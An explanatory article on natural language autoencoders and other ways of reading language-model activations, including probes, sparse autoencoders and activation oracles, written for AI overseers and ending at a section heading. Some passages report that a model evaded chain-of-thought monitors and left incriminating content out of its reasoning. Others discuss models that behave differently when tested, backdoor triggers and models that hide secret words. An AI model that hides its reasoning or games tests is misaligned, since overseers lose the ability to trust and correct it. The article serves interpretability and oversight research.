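# Natural language autoencoders: describing a model's activations in text, and what the text leaves out

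## Activations, and why overseers want them in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that describes a language model's internal state, a list of numbers, in English. One model writes a short text about the state, and the other tries to rebuild the state from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it to examine Anthropic's Claude models before release. The texts mainly interest people who oversee AI systems, such as staff who audit a model and evaluators who advise on whether it is safe to deploy. How far they can trust a text depends on what it leaves out of the state and what it adds.

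### What an activation is

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and then uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The running list at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds a result to it. Layers also move information between positions, so the list at the last word of a paragraph can hold information about the first. Here, an activation is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and the target model is the model whose activations are under study.

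Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented model whose activations have three is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model is processing "The boat drifted towards the bank" and we look at its activation at "bank". Suppose also that the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) represents riverbanks and the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) represents banks that lend money. We find how far an activation points in a direction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products.

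| Stage | Activation at "bank" | River | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any layer | (1.0, 0.0, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| After layer 1, which adds (0.4, 1.2, 0.0) | (1.4, 1.2, 0.5) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| After layer 2, which adds (−0.2, 0.4, 0.1) | (1.2, 1.6, 0.6) | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The token alone is ambiguous, and the starting list holds some of both meanings. The layers then add information about the boat, and the money meaning disappears. Nobody could see this from the list (1.2, 1.6, 0.6) alone, because each of the first two numbers contributes to both meanings. Real networks have the same property. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on the inner workings of language models, describes networks that seem to pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron. It also reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream should in theory have no special significance, but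 that in practice they do. In a real model nobody supplies the directions, so most of the work is finding them.

Researchers can also add a direction to an activation, which is called steering. Adding three times the money direction to the final activation above gives (3.6, −0.2, 0.6), which scores 3.0 for money and, as before, 2.0 for river. If the model then writes about loans, the direction affects its behaviour, which reading activations alone could not have shown. To get a steering vector, researchers often run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement.

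### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a smaller code. The encoder turns the input, h, into the code, and the decoder turns the code into an approximate copy of the input, ĥ. The reconstruction error measures how much the copy differs from the input, usually as the sum of the squared differences, ‖h − ĥ‖². Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the error, averaged over many inputs, is small.

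For the activation (1.2, 1.6, 0.6) used earlier, the code could be a single number, the river score of 2.0. The decoder multiplies the river direction by 2.0 and gets (1.2, 1.6, 0.0). This recovers the first two numbers exactly but loses the third, so the error is 0.6², or 0.36. In an NLA, the encoder is the verbalizer, a model that writes an English text of fewer than 500 tokens. That text is the code, and the decoder is the reconstructor, a model that predicts the activation from the text.

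A small error shows that the code carries information the decoder can use, but a person may not be able to read it. For example, "2.0" means nothing to someone who doesn't know the river direction. The error also doesn't reflect how much the lost information matters to people. Losing the third number adds 0.36 to the error whether that number stood for a comma or for an intention to mislead the user.

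### What outputs and written reasoning leave open

An overseer can learn from a model's answers and from its chain of thought (the intermediate steps some models write out before answering), but much of what a model computes never becomes text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used twenty small models that had each learned to guide a user towards a secret word without stating it. Their transcripts contain hints but not the word, even when the prompt asks for it directly. Tests pose a similar problem. If a model represents that it is being tested, it might behave differently elsewhere, so its good behaviour in the test is ambiguous, and the transcript may not mention the test at all.

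Written reasoning has become less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its own chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in OpenAI's tests on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for Sol. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to, so it shows what the model can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text and rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall. It still concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond the chain of thought, and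 Financial Express lists activation monitoring among those it is investigating. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better still at evading monitors in some tests. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which pass the residual stream through the same layers repeatedly, would set a precedent and eventually lead to models whose reasoning steps people cannot read at all.

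### Earlier ways of reading an activation

Researchers were reading activations long before NLAs, and what separates the methods is mostly what each one needs in advance.

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects activations from texts labelled as having or lacking some property, then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the first group and negative for the second. With enough labelled sentences about rivers and lenders, a probe on the toy model would recover something close to the directions in the table. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, people have used probes to find representations of honesty, of space and time coordinates, and of the state of a game. A probe takes little compute and its arithmetic is transparent, but it tests for only one concept, chosen beforehand, so an overseer learns nothing about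 concepts they did not think to test for.

The logit lens needs no labels. A language model's final matrix, the unembedding, turns the finished residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to an activation from a middle layer. For the boat sentence, it might put most of the probability on "river", "shore" and "mud". Because the vocabulary is fixed, the result is a ranked list of tokens, which can hint at a topic but can't express who believes what, or that one thing is the reason for another. Sparse autoencoders replace the token vocabulary with a learned dictionary of directions, which people or models label afterwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say sparse autoencoders share the same limitation, because every reading is a weighted sum of items from a fixed set.

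A language model can be used to describe an activation in sentences. The simplest method is to patch the activation into a prompt. The researcher writes something like "Document: ?", replaces the numbers that represent the question mark with the activation, and lets the model continue. This takes no training, but the result depends heavily on the prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) includes a trial on a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with activations averaged over a scientific document. When the prompt asked for the document's specific topic, the model produced text saying the document was empty. When the prompt only announced a scientific abstract, the continuation contained some information about the topic. Even after a search over layers, numbers of slots and decoding styles, 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. The trial was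 a baseline for a rival method, and averaging over a whole document probably blurs the signal, so it is weak evidence of how well patching can work at its best. These limitations less easily explain the sensitivity to wording. A likely cause is that the model's training never put a mid-layer vector in that position, a mismatch that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats as inherent in the approach.

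The natural remedy is to train a model for the task, as Pan, Chen and Steinhardt did with LatentQA. They had an off-the-shelf model write prompts that fix some attribute of the target model's behaviour, such as a persona, along with questions and answers about that attribute. They then ran the target model on the prompts, stored its activations, and trained a second model to answer the questions from those activations. The result may be fragile, since the Doc2LoRA researchers tried to use LatentQA as a baseline and could not reproduce it from the released code and checkpoint.

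Karvonen and colleagues widened the training and called the resulting models activation oracles. An oracle's prompt holds a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question in ordinary English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the residual stream h at its placeholder, scaled to the same length as what is already there:

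h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling lets the oracle take activations from different layers, or differences between activations, without separate calibration. Training used about a million examples: questions about system prompts from Pan and colleagues' dataset, seven classification datasets recast as yes-or-no questions, and predictions of up to twenty tokens before or after the activations' position in a text. The prediction task needs no human labels, so any text can provide more examples.

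On the secret-word models, the oracle named the word only 21% of the time, though the best earlier interpretability method did so just 4% of the time. The oracle had never trained on activations from those models, and the word was not in the text they were processing, so it must have got the word from the activations. Success is harder to interpret when the answer is in the surrounding text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can rebuild that text from the activation, answer from the rebuilt text, and score as well as one that reads the model's state directly.

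An oracle has to be asked a question, and the wording can affect how well it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that simple rewordings moved the scores by as much as ten per cent in either direction, though they attribute part of this to their minimal training recipe. They also point out that a question can suggest its own answer. If asked whether the target model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can give a plausible yes without using the activation at all. Researchers must also know the right answer to every training question, and nobody knows the answers for most of what goes on inside a model. An NLA needs neither questions nor known answers, because its text is scored against the activation itself.

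### Omission, invention and irrelevance

Without an answer key, it is unclear whether a description is any good. One way it can fail is by leaving something out. "A riverside scene" is a fair account of the toy activation, but it omits whatever the third number stood for. A longer text might include that, but some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with an implanted backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on some behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. Omissions are a problem for an overseer because, when a description doesn't mention deception, the overseer can't tell from the text whether the activation contained no sign of it or the verbalizer left it out.

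A description can also contain false claims, usually called confabulations. If it reads "a boat nears the bank of the Danube", a reader can check the original sentence and see that it doesn't mention the Danube. Readers can't check a claim about the model this way, such as a claim that it suspects a test. A claim may also be true but not come from the activation. The verbalizer is a full language model that can infer from a boat that there is water nearby, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could in principle infer more than the activation encodes. An overseer would then mistake the verbalizer's inference for the target model's state.

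Even a complete and accurate description of an activation may not explain what the model does next. The activation at "bank" represents a river, but if the next token is a full stop, grammar probably determined that token. Similarly, suppose a description correctly reports that a model represents its situation as a test, and the model then declines to blackmail anyone. It may have declined because it represented the situation as a test, or it might have declined anyway. Neuronpedia makes the general point that representations alone do not explain how a model does things. Finding out requires steering, which means changing the representation and observing the behaviour. A strong enough push in any direction can disturb a model's output, so when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered with a vector built from an edited description, they also tested a random vector as a control.

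## Descriptions from sparse autoencoders

Like an NLA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reconstruct activations, but it encodes each one as a short list of directions, which get their names only after training. A description from an SAE can therefore fail because the list leaves out part of the activation or because the names don't fit the directions.

### From an activation to a list of latents

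Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because single units inside a network seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues gave an explanation in the Transformer Circuits Thread. A network can represent more concepts than its activations have numbers if only a few concepts are present at a time. This sparsity also makes it possible to work out which concepts produced a given activation. An SAE relies on this sparsity by using a dictionary with many more directions, or latents, than the activation has numbers, but allowing only a few of them to be used for any one activation.

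Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper in defence of SAEs, give a common form of the network. With h as the activation, it is:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc))

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a constant vector from the activation and computes a score for every latent, in the same way as the river and money scores earlier. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative score to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by its latent's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖². An older form has no fixed K and minimises

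‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the scores. Every active latent then adds to the loss, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Real dictionaries are large. One that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested on Google's Gemma-2-9B has about 131,000 latents, of which 114 are active at a typical token.

Suppose the activation at "bank" in the earlier example has two more numbers, making it (1.2, 1.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3), and an SAE with six latents can use three at a time. The constants b are zero, and the encoder and decoder use the same directions. The names in the first column are for convenience, since the latents don't have names yet.

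| Latent | Direction | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Boats | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Past-tense narration | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow movement | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Money | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0, 0) | 0.0 | 0 |
| Aircraft | (0, −0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | −0.48 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2.0 times the river direction, 0.6 times boats and 0.5 times past-tense narration, which gives (1.2, 1.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0). The remainder is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.3) and the error is 0.09. A reader of the three active latents learns about the river and the boat but not that the boat was drifting. The dictionary has a latent for slow movement, but the limit of three excluded it. If the dictionary had no such latent, the active latents and the remainder would be the same, so the reader couldn't tell whether the latent was excluded or missing from the dictionary.

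### From a latent to a label

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that neither loss rewards directions that people can understand. An SAE whose latents were all unreadable mixtures would do just as well if its error were as small. In practice, many latents are readable. For example, early SAEs on a one-layer model had latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. But someone has to check whether each latent is readable, and there are far too many to check by hand.

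OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) automated this for neurons, the individual units inside a layer, each of which outputs a single number. GPT-4 received passages on which a neuron was active and proposed an explanation. A model then predicted the neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activity. Researchers later applied the procedure to SAE latents. For the boats latent, the passages might mention ferries, canoes and a tanker, and the labelling model might answer "boats and ships". A second model, given only that label and some new passages, would estimate how active the latent is at each word. Peng and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which a model marks the texts that contain the named concept and researchers compare the marks with the latent's values.

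The first scores were poor. Of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI found most of those neurons uninteresting. SAE latents are generally easier to label, which is much of their appeal, but an average score can make them look more readable than they are. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that the usual average counts every latent equally, so a few unreadable latents that are active all the time barely lower it. A reader would see those latents most often, so the researchers suggest weighting each score by how often the latent is active.

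A label can also score well and still be wrong. If nearly every boat in the test passages were a fishing boat, "fishing" would predict the latent's activity about as well as "boats", but it would fail on a passage about warships. Šekrst and Geld, citing the OpenAI researchers, point out that prediction tests in general can't distinguish what a direction represents from something that usually accompanies it. Kantamneni and colleagues found some plainly wrong labels in the Gemma dictionary. They measured how well single latents classified texts using AUC, the chance that a random text with some property scores higher than a random text without it, where guessing gives 0.5. One latent identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

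Labels can also miss what weak activations mean, because the labelling model usually works from the passages with the strongest ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on sea voyages in general and on steam engines of the period. If this neuron were labelled "the Titanic", a weak activation on a passage about steam engines would look like a reference to the ship. Weak activations may have little effect on the model's predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. But this is an average, and it was measured on neurons, not SAE latents. The effect could be larger on the rare inputs that audits are often about.

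### SAEs against simple probes

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should need less data than a probe on the raw activation and should pick up fewer accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers and fitted a classifier, or SAE probe, to them. They then compared SAE probes with other methods and, for each dataset, selected the method that did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average performance on the test data. When training data was scarce or unbalanced,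 including them brought no average improvement. When some training labels were deliberately made wrong, SAE probes did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

An earlier study had found that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes, and the results seem to differ because of the baseline. That study pooled latent activity over every token of a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. With last-token probes, SAEs did better on 2.2% of datasets. In a trial on 60 datasets, pooling the SAE latents raised this to 19.6%, but the figure dropped to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

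Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and a single latent reached an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French for "living room" at all. It detected the phrase in English and perhaps a few similar languages, rather than the concept of a living room. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", would not warn an overseer of this. This is a good example of what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call unpredictable coverage gaps in a dictionary.

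Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to oversight, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and tested on others. The test data also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

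So the dictionary had no latent for harmful intent, or at least none that matched the researchers' definition. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the missing latent is not a fault in the SAE, and the probe was adding up many related concepts. However, Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ in place of the activation h, with no limit on the number of latents. These probes were also significantly worse on the new jailbreaks, which suggests that the SAE failed to reconstruct some of the information about harmful intent. Knowing what information the remainder contains is more useful than knowing only its size.

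Better reconstruction may not solve the problem either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released over two years and found only a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend in probing performance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

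Wu and colleagues got similar results in a study of 500 concepts, according to a summary by Peng and colleagues. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model whether a text contained a concept, detected the concepts better than SAEs did. An ordinary instruction in the prompt also worked better than SAEs at getting a model to bring a concept into its answers. After these results, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental work on SAEs a lower priority, although they kept SAEs as a tool and still saw promise in some uses, including auditing.

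### The replies of SAE proponents

Peng and colleagues accept these results but think the researchers tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. In every failed test, the researchers chose a concept in advance and then tried to detect it or act on it. A probe trained for that concept should do better, since it uses the full activation and the SAE's reconstruction contains strictly less information. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. In one of the paper's examples, researchers gave an SAE news headlines and picked out the latents that predicted how many readers clicked. Raters found the hypotheses based on those latents' concepts more helpful than hypotheses from other methods. In another example, researchers used a method closely related to SAEs to show that a model writing a couplet already represented the rhyme word "rabbit" at the end of the first line.

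Unreliable latents do less harm in this kind of work. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that questions in headlines attract clicks, they can mark every headline that contains a question and check whether those headlines get more clicks, without using the latent again. An auditor can likewise treat an active latent as a lead and test it by changing the prompt or steering the model. But an inactive latent is poor evidence that a concept is absent, as the French sentences about living rooms showed.

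Sam Marks, later a co-author of the NLA paper, objected to the probing experiments in an exchange about the DeepMind results. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the labels and decide which latents the classifier should use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the probing results were only part of the reason for the change of direction, along with missing latents, low sensitivity and the lack of convincing successes.

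Kantamneni and colleagues ran something close to the test that Marks wanted, with a language model in place of the person. The model ranked eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task, and the researchers dropped the less relevant ones. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUC on altered test data, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses from altering the data. Choosing latents by their labels can help, but it can't make a latent respond to a language it doesn't cover.

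SAEs have a better record at finding faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues' SAEs revealed formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts that a probe could have exploited. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and when its activations conflicted with the labels in a standard grammar dataset, the labels were often wrong. An ordinary probe later revealed the same problem, but individual SAE latents are easier to inspect than a probe that combines many signals. Most overseers may want SAEs for this purpose, to find things to check.

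### Labelling neurons without a dictionary

The case for SAEs depends on neurons being too tangled to label directly. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's 2023 labelling project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this assumption is mostly wrong. He did a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counted these two "poles" separately. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. If he is right, researchers could work without the learned dictionary and the remainder it leaves, since neurons are parts of the original network.

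In 2023, OpenAI's most generous measure counted 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the comparison with that figure is not like for like, because the models and the standards have both changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a comparison that at least keeps the model the same. Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, though he says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

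Some of the support comes from other groups. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing how a model reaches an output takes as few neurons as SAE latents. This result is about the number of units, so it doesn't show that each unit has a simple meaning.

In November, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested the descriptions themselves. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each. In the detection test, a model given only the description judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy contrast, because almost any description mentioning American states would separate the passages for a Colorado neuron from random ones. A label that named something closely correlated with what the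 neuron represents could also pass.

Simulation is a more demanding test. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its activity with values that a model had guessed for each token from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The result applies only to strong activations, but unlike a prediction score, it depends on how the model uses the neuron. The researchers also had a model write new text from the description, and some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description of something only loosely correlated with a neuron's activity would be unlikely to produce such text, but a description that does produce it could still omit other things the neuron responds to.

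IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes a sceptical response from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the studies by Kantamneni and Smith. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of Cammarata's examples still look mixed. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning might do something different in combination with another. The same doubt applies to SAE latents.

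Even a perfect set of neuron labels would leave part of an activation undescribed, because neurons supply only part of what the layers add to the residual stream. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, also add to it, and they contain no neurons of this kind.

### Answers written from a sparse list of concepts

SAE labels are fixed in advance, so a reader still has to work out what a list such as "river, boats, past-tense narration" means for the question at hand. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, used a language model to do this. Their encoder, like an SAE's, has many concepts (32,768) and keeps only the 16 with the highest scores at each token. A second matrix turns those scores back into a vector. The decoder, a copy of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives this vector and a question, but not the original activation, and writes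 an answer. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its choice of concepts can't depend on what is asked.

The training differs from that of an SAE because it doesn't involve reconstruction. The researchers cut web passages into three pieces of 16 tokens. The target model processed the first two pieces, the encoder compressed its activations on the middle one, and the decoder had to predict the last. This method needs no labels and rewards concepts that help predict what comes next. Nearly a third of the concepts stopped being active during a run on 72 million tokens, so the researchers added a loss term that pulled unused concepts towards current activations. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumed about its user, such as whether the user was married.

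How much the bottleneck reduces accuracy depends on the task. The decoder had not trained on questions about the user's age and gender, but it answered them about as well as LatentQA, which has the same design but works from whole activations. It did poorly when the researchers used an ordinary SAE as the encoder. On a jailbreak that disguised dangerous requests as a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful content in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. On another jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate. Removing it also helped the decoder detect when the target model had secretly received the answer to a maths question. In both cases, the activation contained the information, but the 16 concepts didn't carry enough of it.

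In return, a reader can trace an answer to a short list of concepts. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the target model was more concerned about the user or itself when it refused harmful requests. The target model usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability in about half of the cases. As support, the researchers found that one concept was among the most active in 48 of the 50 refusals. Its label covers legal or formal contexts, but also full stops and references to future events. A concept that responds to full stops could be active on almost any prompt, so its activity in 48 refusals is weaker evidence than it seems.

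A second case is more convincing because evidence from an intervention supports it, and that evidence doesn't depend on anyone's labels. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When the decoder was asked what the model was considering, it mentioned dates or times about 30% of the time. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

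The labels can also mislead a reader when the answer is correct. For one user whom the target model classified as a man, the relevant concepts were labeled with the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appeared in the conversation. The decoder could use them as signs of a male user, but someone who read only the labels might have thought that the model was representing a particular person named Jeff. Huang and colleagues also found that ordinary SAEs can still be better for a human reader. When they added a known concept to the model's activations, the SAE's labels named it directly more often than their own encoder's labels did. With enough training data, SAEs that could use 50 latents at a time also got better label scores.

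## How a natural language autoencoder is built and trained

An NLA encodes activations as English text, so it needs no dictionary or labels. But any text that helps the reconstructor, even gibberish, improves the reconstruction score, so part of the training exists only to keep the text readable.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Researchers start with three copies of one language model, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short introduction to the method. One copy, the target model, supplies the activations and never changes. The other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

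The verbalizer works from a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector goes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's embedding (the list of numbers that first represents a token in the model) with the activation, and the verbalizer then writes a description one token at a time. Since the prompt never changes, two descriptions can differ only because of differences in the activations or randomness in sampling.

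The first layer of a language model never normally receives a mid-layer activation, so the activation's scale matters. The researchers rescale the activation to a fixed length, α, which in the open models is much longer than a typical embedding. They haven't studied closely why this works, but they suspect that a long vector gets through the early layers almost unchanged and reaches layers that can interpret it. This is plausible because if the early layers together add a vector of length 5 to one of length 100, its direction turns by less than three degrees, whereas the same addition could completely cancel a vector of length 5.

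To choose α, the researchers try several values. For each value, they train the verbalizer once with the right text for each activation and once with randomly assigned texts. A bigger gap between the two final losses means the verbalizer is extracting more information from the activation. Across a range of open models, a good value is roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer. The verbalizer is fairly sensitive to α, and the researchers didn't adjust it later in training. In informal trials, a learned transformation of the activation worked slightly better than a constant.

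The reconstructor is a copy of the target model without the layers that come after the one under study. If the activations come from layer 41, the reconstructor has 41 layers. It receives the description inside a short fixed prompt, and the researchers take its activation a at the last token. A learned matrix W and a learned list of constants b (together, an affine map) turn this into the reconstruction:

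ĥ = W a + b

Cutting the model off at this layer saves computation. It probably also makes the task easier, since the reconstructor's activations there start out in the same format as the ones it has to reproduce. kitft's *NLA Models*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the sizes of two released pairs. For Gemma-3-27B, the verbalizer has 27 billion parameters and the reconstructor has 19 billion. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures are 71 billion and 47 billion.

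### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

Let AV(·|h) be the verbalizer's probability distribution over descriptions of an activation h, and let AR(z) be the activation that the reconstructor predicts from a description z. The verbalizer and the reconstructor train to reduce a single loss:

L = E_h E_z ‖h − AR(z)‖², with z drawn from AV(·|h)

This is the reconstruction error used earlier, averaged over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each one. The size of L means little without a baseline. The researchers compare it with the error of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always predicts the average activation, h̄. This gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

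FVE = 1 − L / E_h ‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 0 is no better than predicting the average every time, and 1 is exact recovery.

Another common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The two measures are easy to connect here, because the researchers rescale every activation to length 1. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, rescale the reconstruction as well, in which case

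‖h − ĥ‖² = 2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

Suppose the variance, E_h ‖h − h̄‖², is 0.6; the actual value depends on the model and the layer. An FVE of 0.7 then means that L is (1 − 0.7) × 0.6 = 0.18, so the average cosine similarity is 1 − 0.18/2 = 0.91.

| FVE | Average error | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.805 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

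FVE is more informative than cosine similarity. Activations from one layer tend to have a lot in common, and a reconstructor can learn the common part without using the description. Doing so raises cosine similarity but not FVE, so a cosine similarity as high as 0.70 corresponds here to an FVE of zero.

Even at an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction misses a lot. An error of 0.18 means that the difference between the activation and its reconstruction has length √0.18, or about 0.42, when the activation has length 1. The cosine similarity for a given FVE depends on the variance. If the variance were 0.2, an FVE of 0.7 would mean a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the same FVE in two models needn't mean equally close reconstructions.

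### The warm start

The verbalizer can't start as a plain copy of the target model. The target model was never trained with mid-layer activations as embeddings, so the copy writes nonsense about them, and joint training from this point is unstable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while FVE rose, evidently because the two models were using a code that nobody else could read.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training on summaries, which they call a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and store the target model's activation at the last token before each cut. They then give the text before the cut to another model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the prompt, they explain that a language model has to predict what comes next, and they ask for the four or five features that matter most for the prediction, starting with the most important. Each feature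 should take about 5 to 15 words, and the whole answer can be 150–200 words long. The last feature must describe the very end of the text. They give examples such as an unclosed bracket, the conventions of a genre, or an argument that now needs its first piece of evidence.

The researchers acknowledge that this prompt is leading. Asking for a literal summary would have been more neutral, but they wanted text similar to what the verbalizer would eventually write, which is a description of what a model is processing.

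One example is a passage about court politics under Korea's Joseon dynasty, which breaks off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Opus's summary starts with the dynasty's name, which needs completing. It then covers the move to the next day's cabinet meeting, the formal tone of a chronicle, and the likelihood of quoted dialogue about the fate of a man named Jo, before returning to the unfinished word. The summary is a sensible account of the passage, but Opus never received the activation, so the whole summary is a guess, based on the text, about what a language model might represent.

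The researchers then train the verbalizer to write each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to predict each activation from the matching summary. This usually brings FVE to about 0.3–0.4. So the pair gets perhaps halfway to its final score by training on guesses about the text, before any training rewards the verbalizer for describing activations well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully. When a passage comes from a chat, Opus may guess what an AI assistant is thinking, and those guesses could shape what the verbalizer later writes about assistants. The researchers reduced this risk by using few chats, since other text, such as a page of history, leaves less room for such guesses. About 95% of the text used to train the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the rest came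 from transcripts of earlier Claude models.

The summaries consist of short paragraphs with bold headings, and the verbalizer still writes this way at the end of training. It is harder to tell how much of the summaries' content lasts, and researchers have since tested this by altering the warm start.

### One training step

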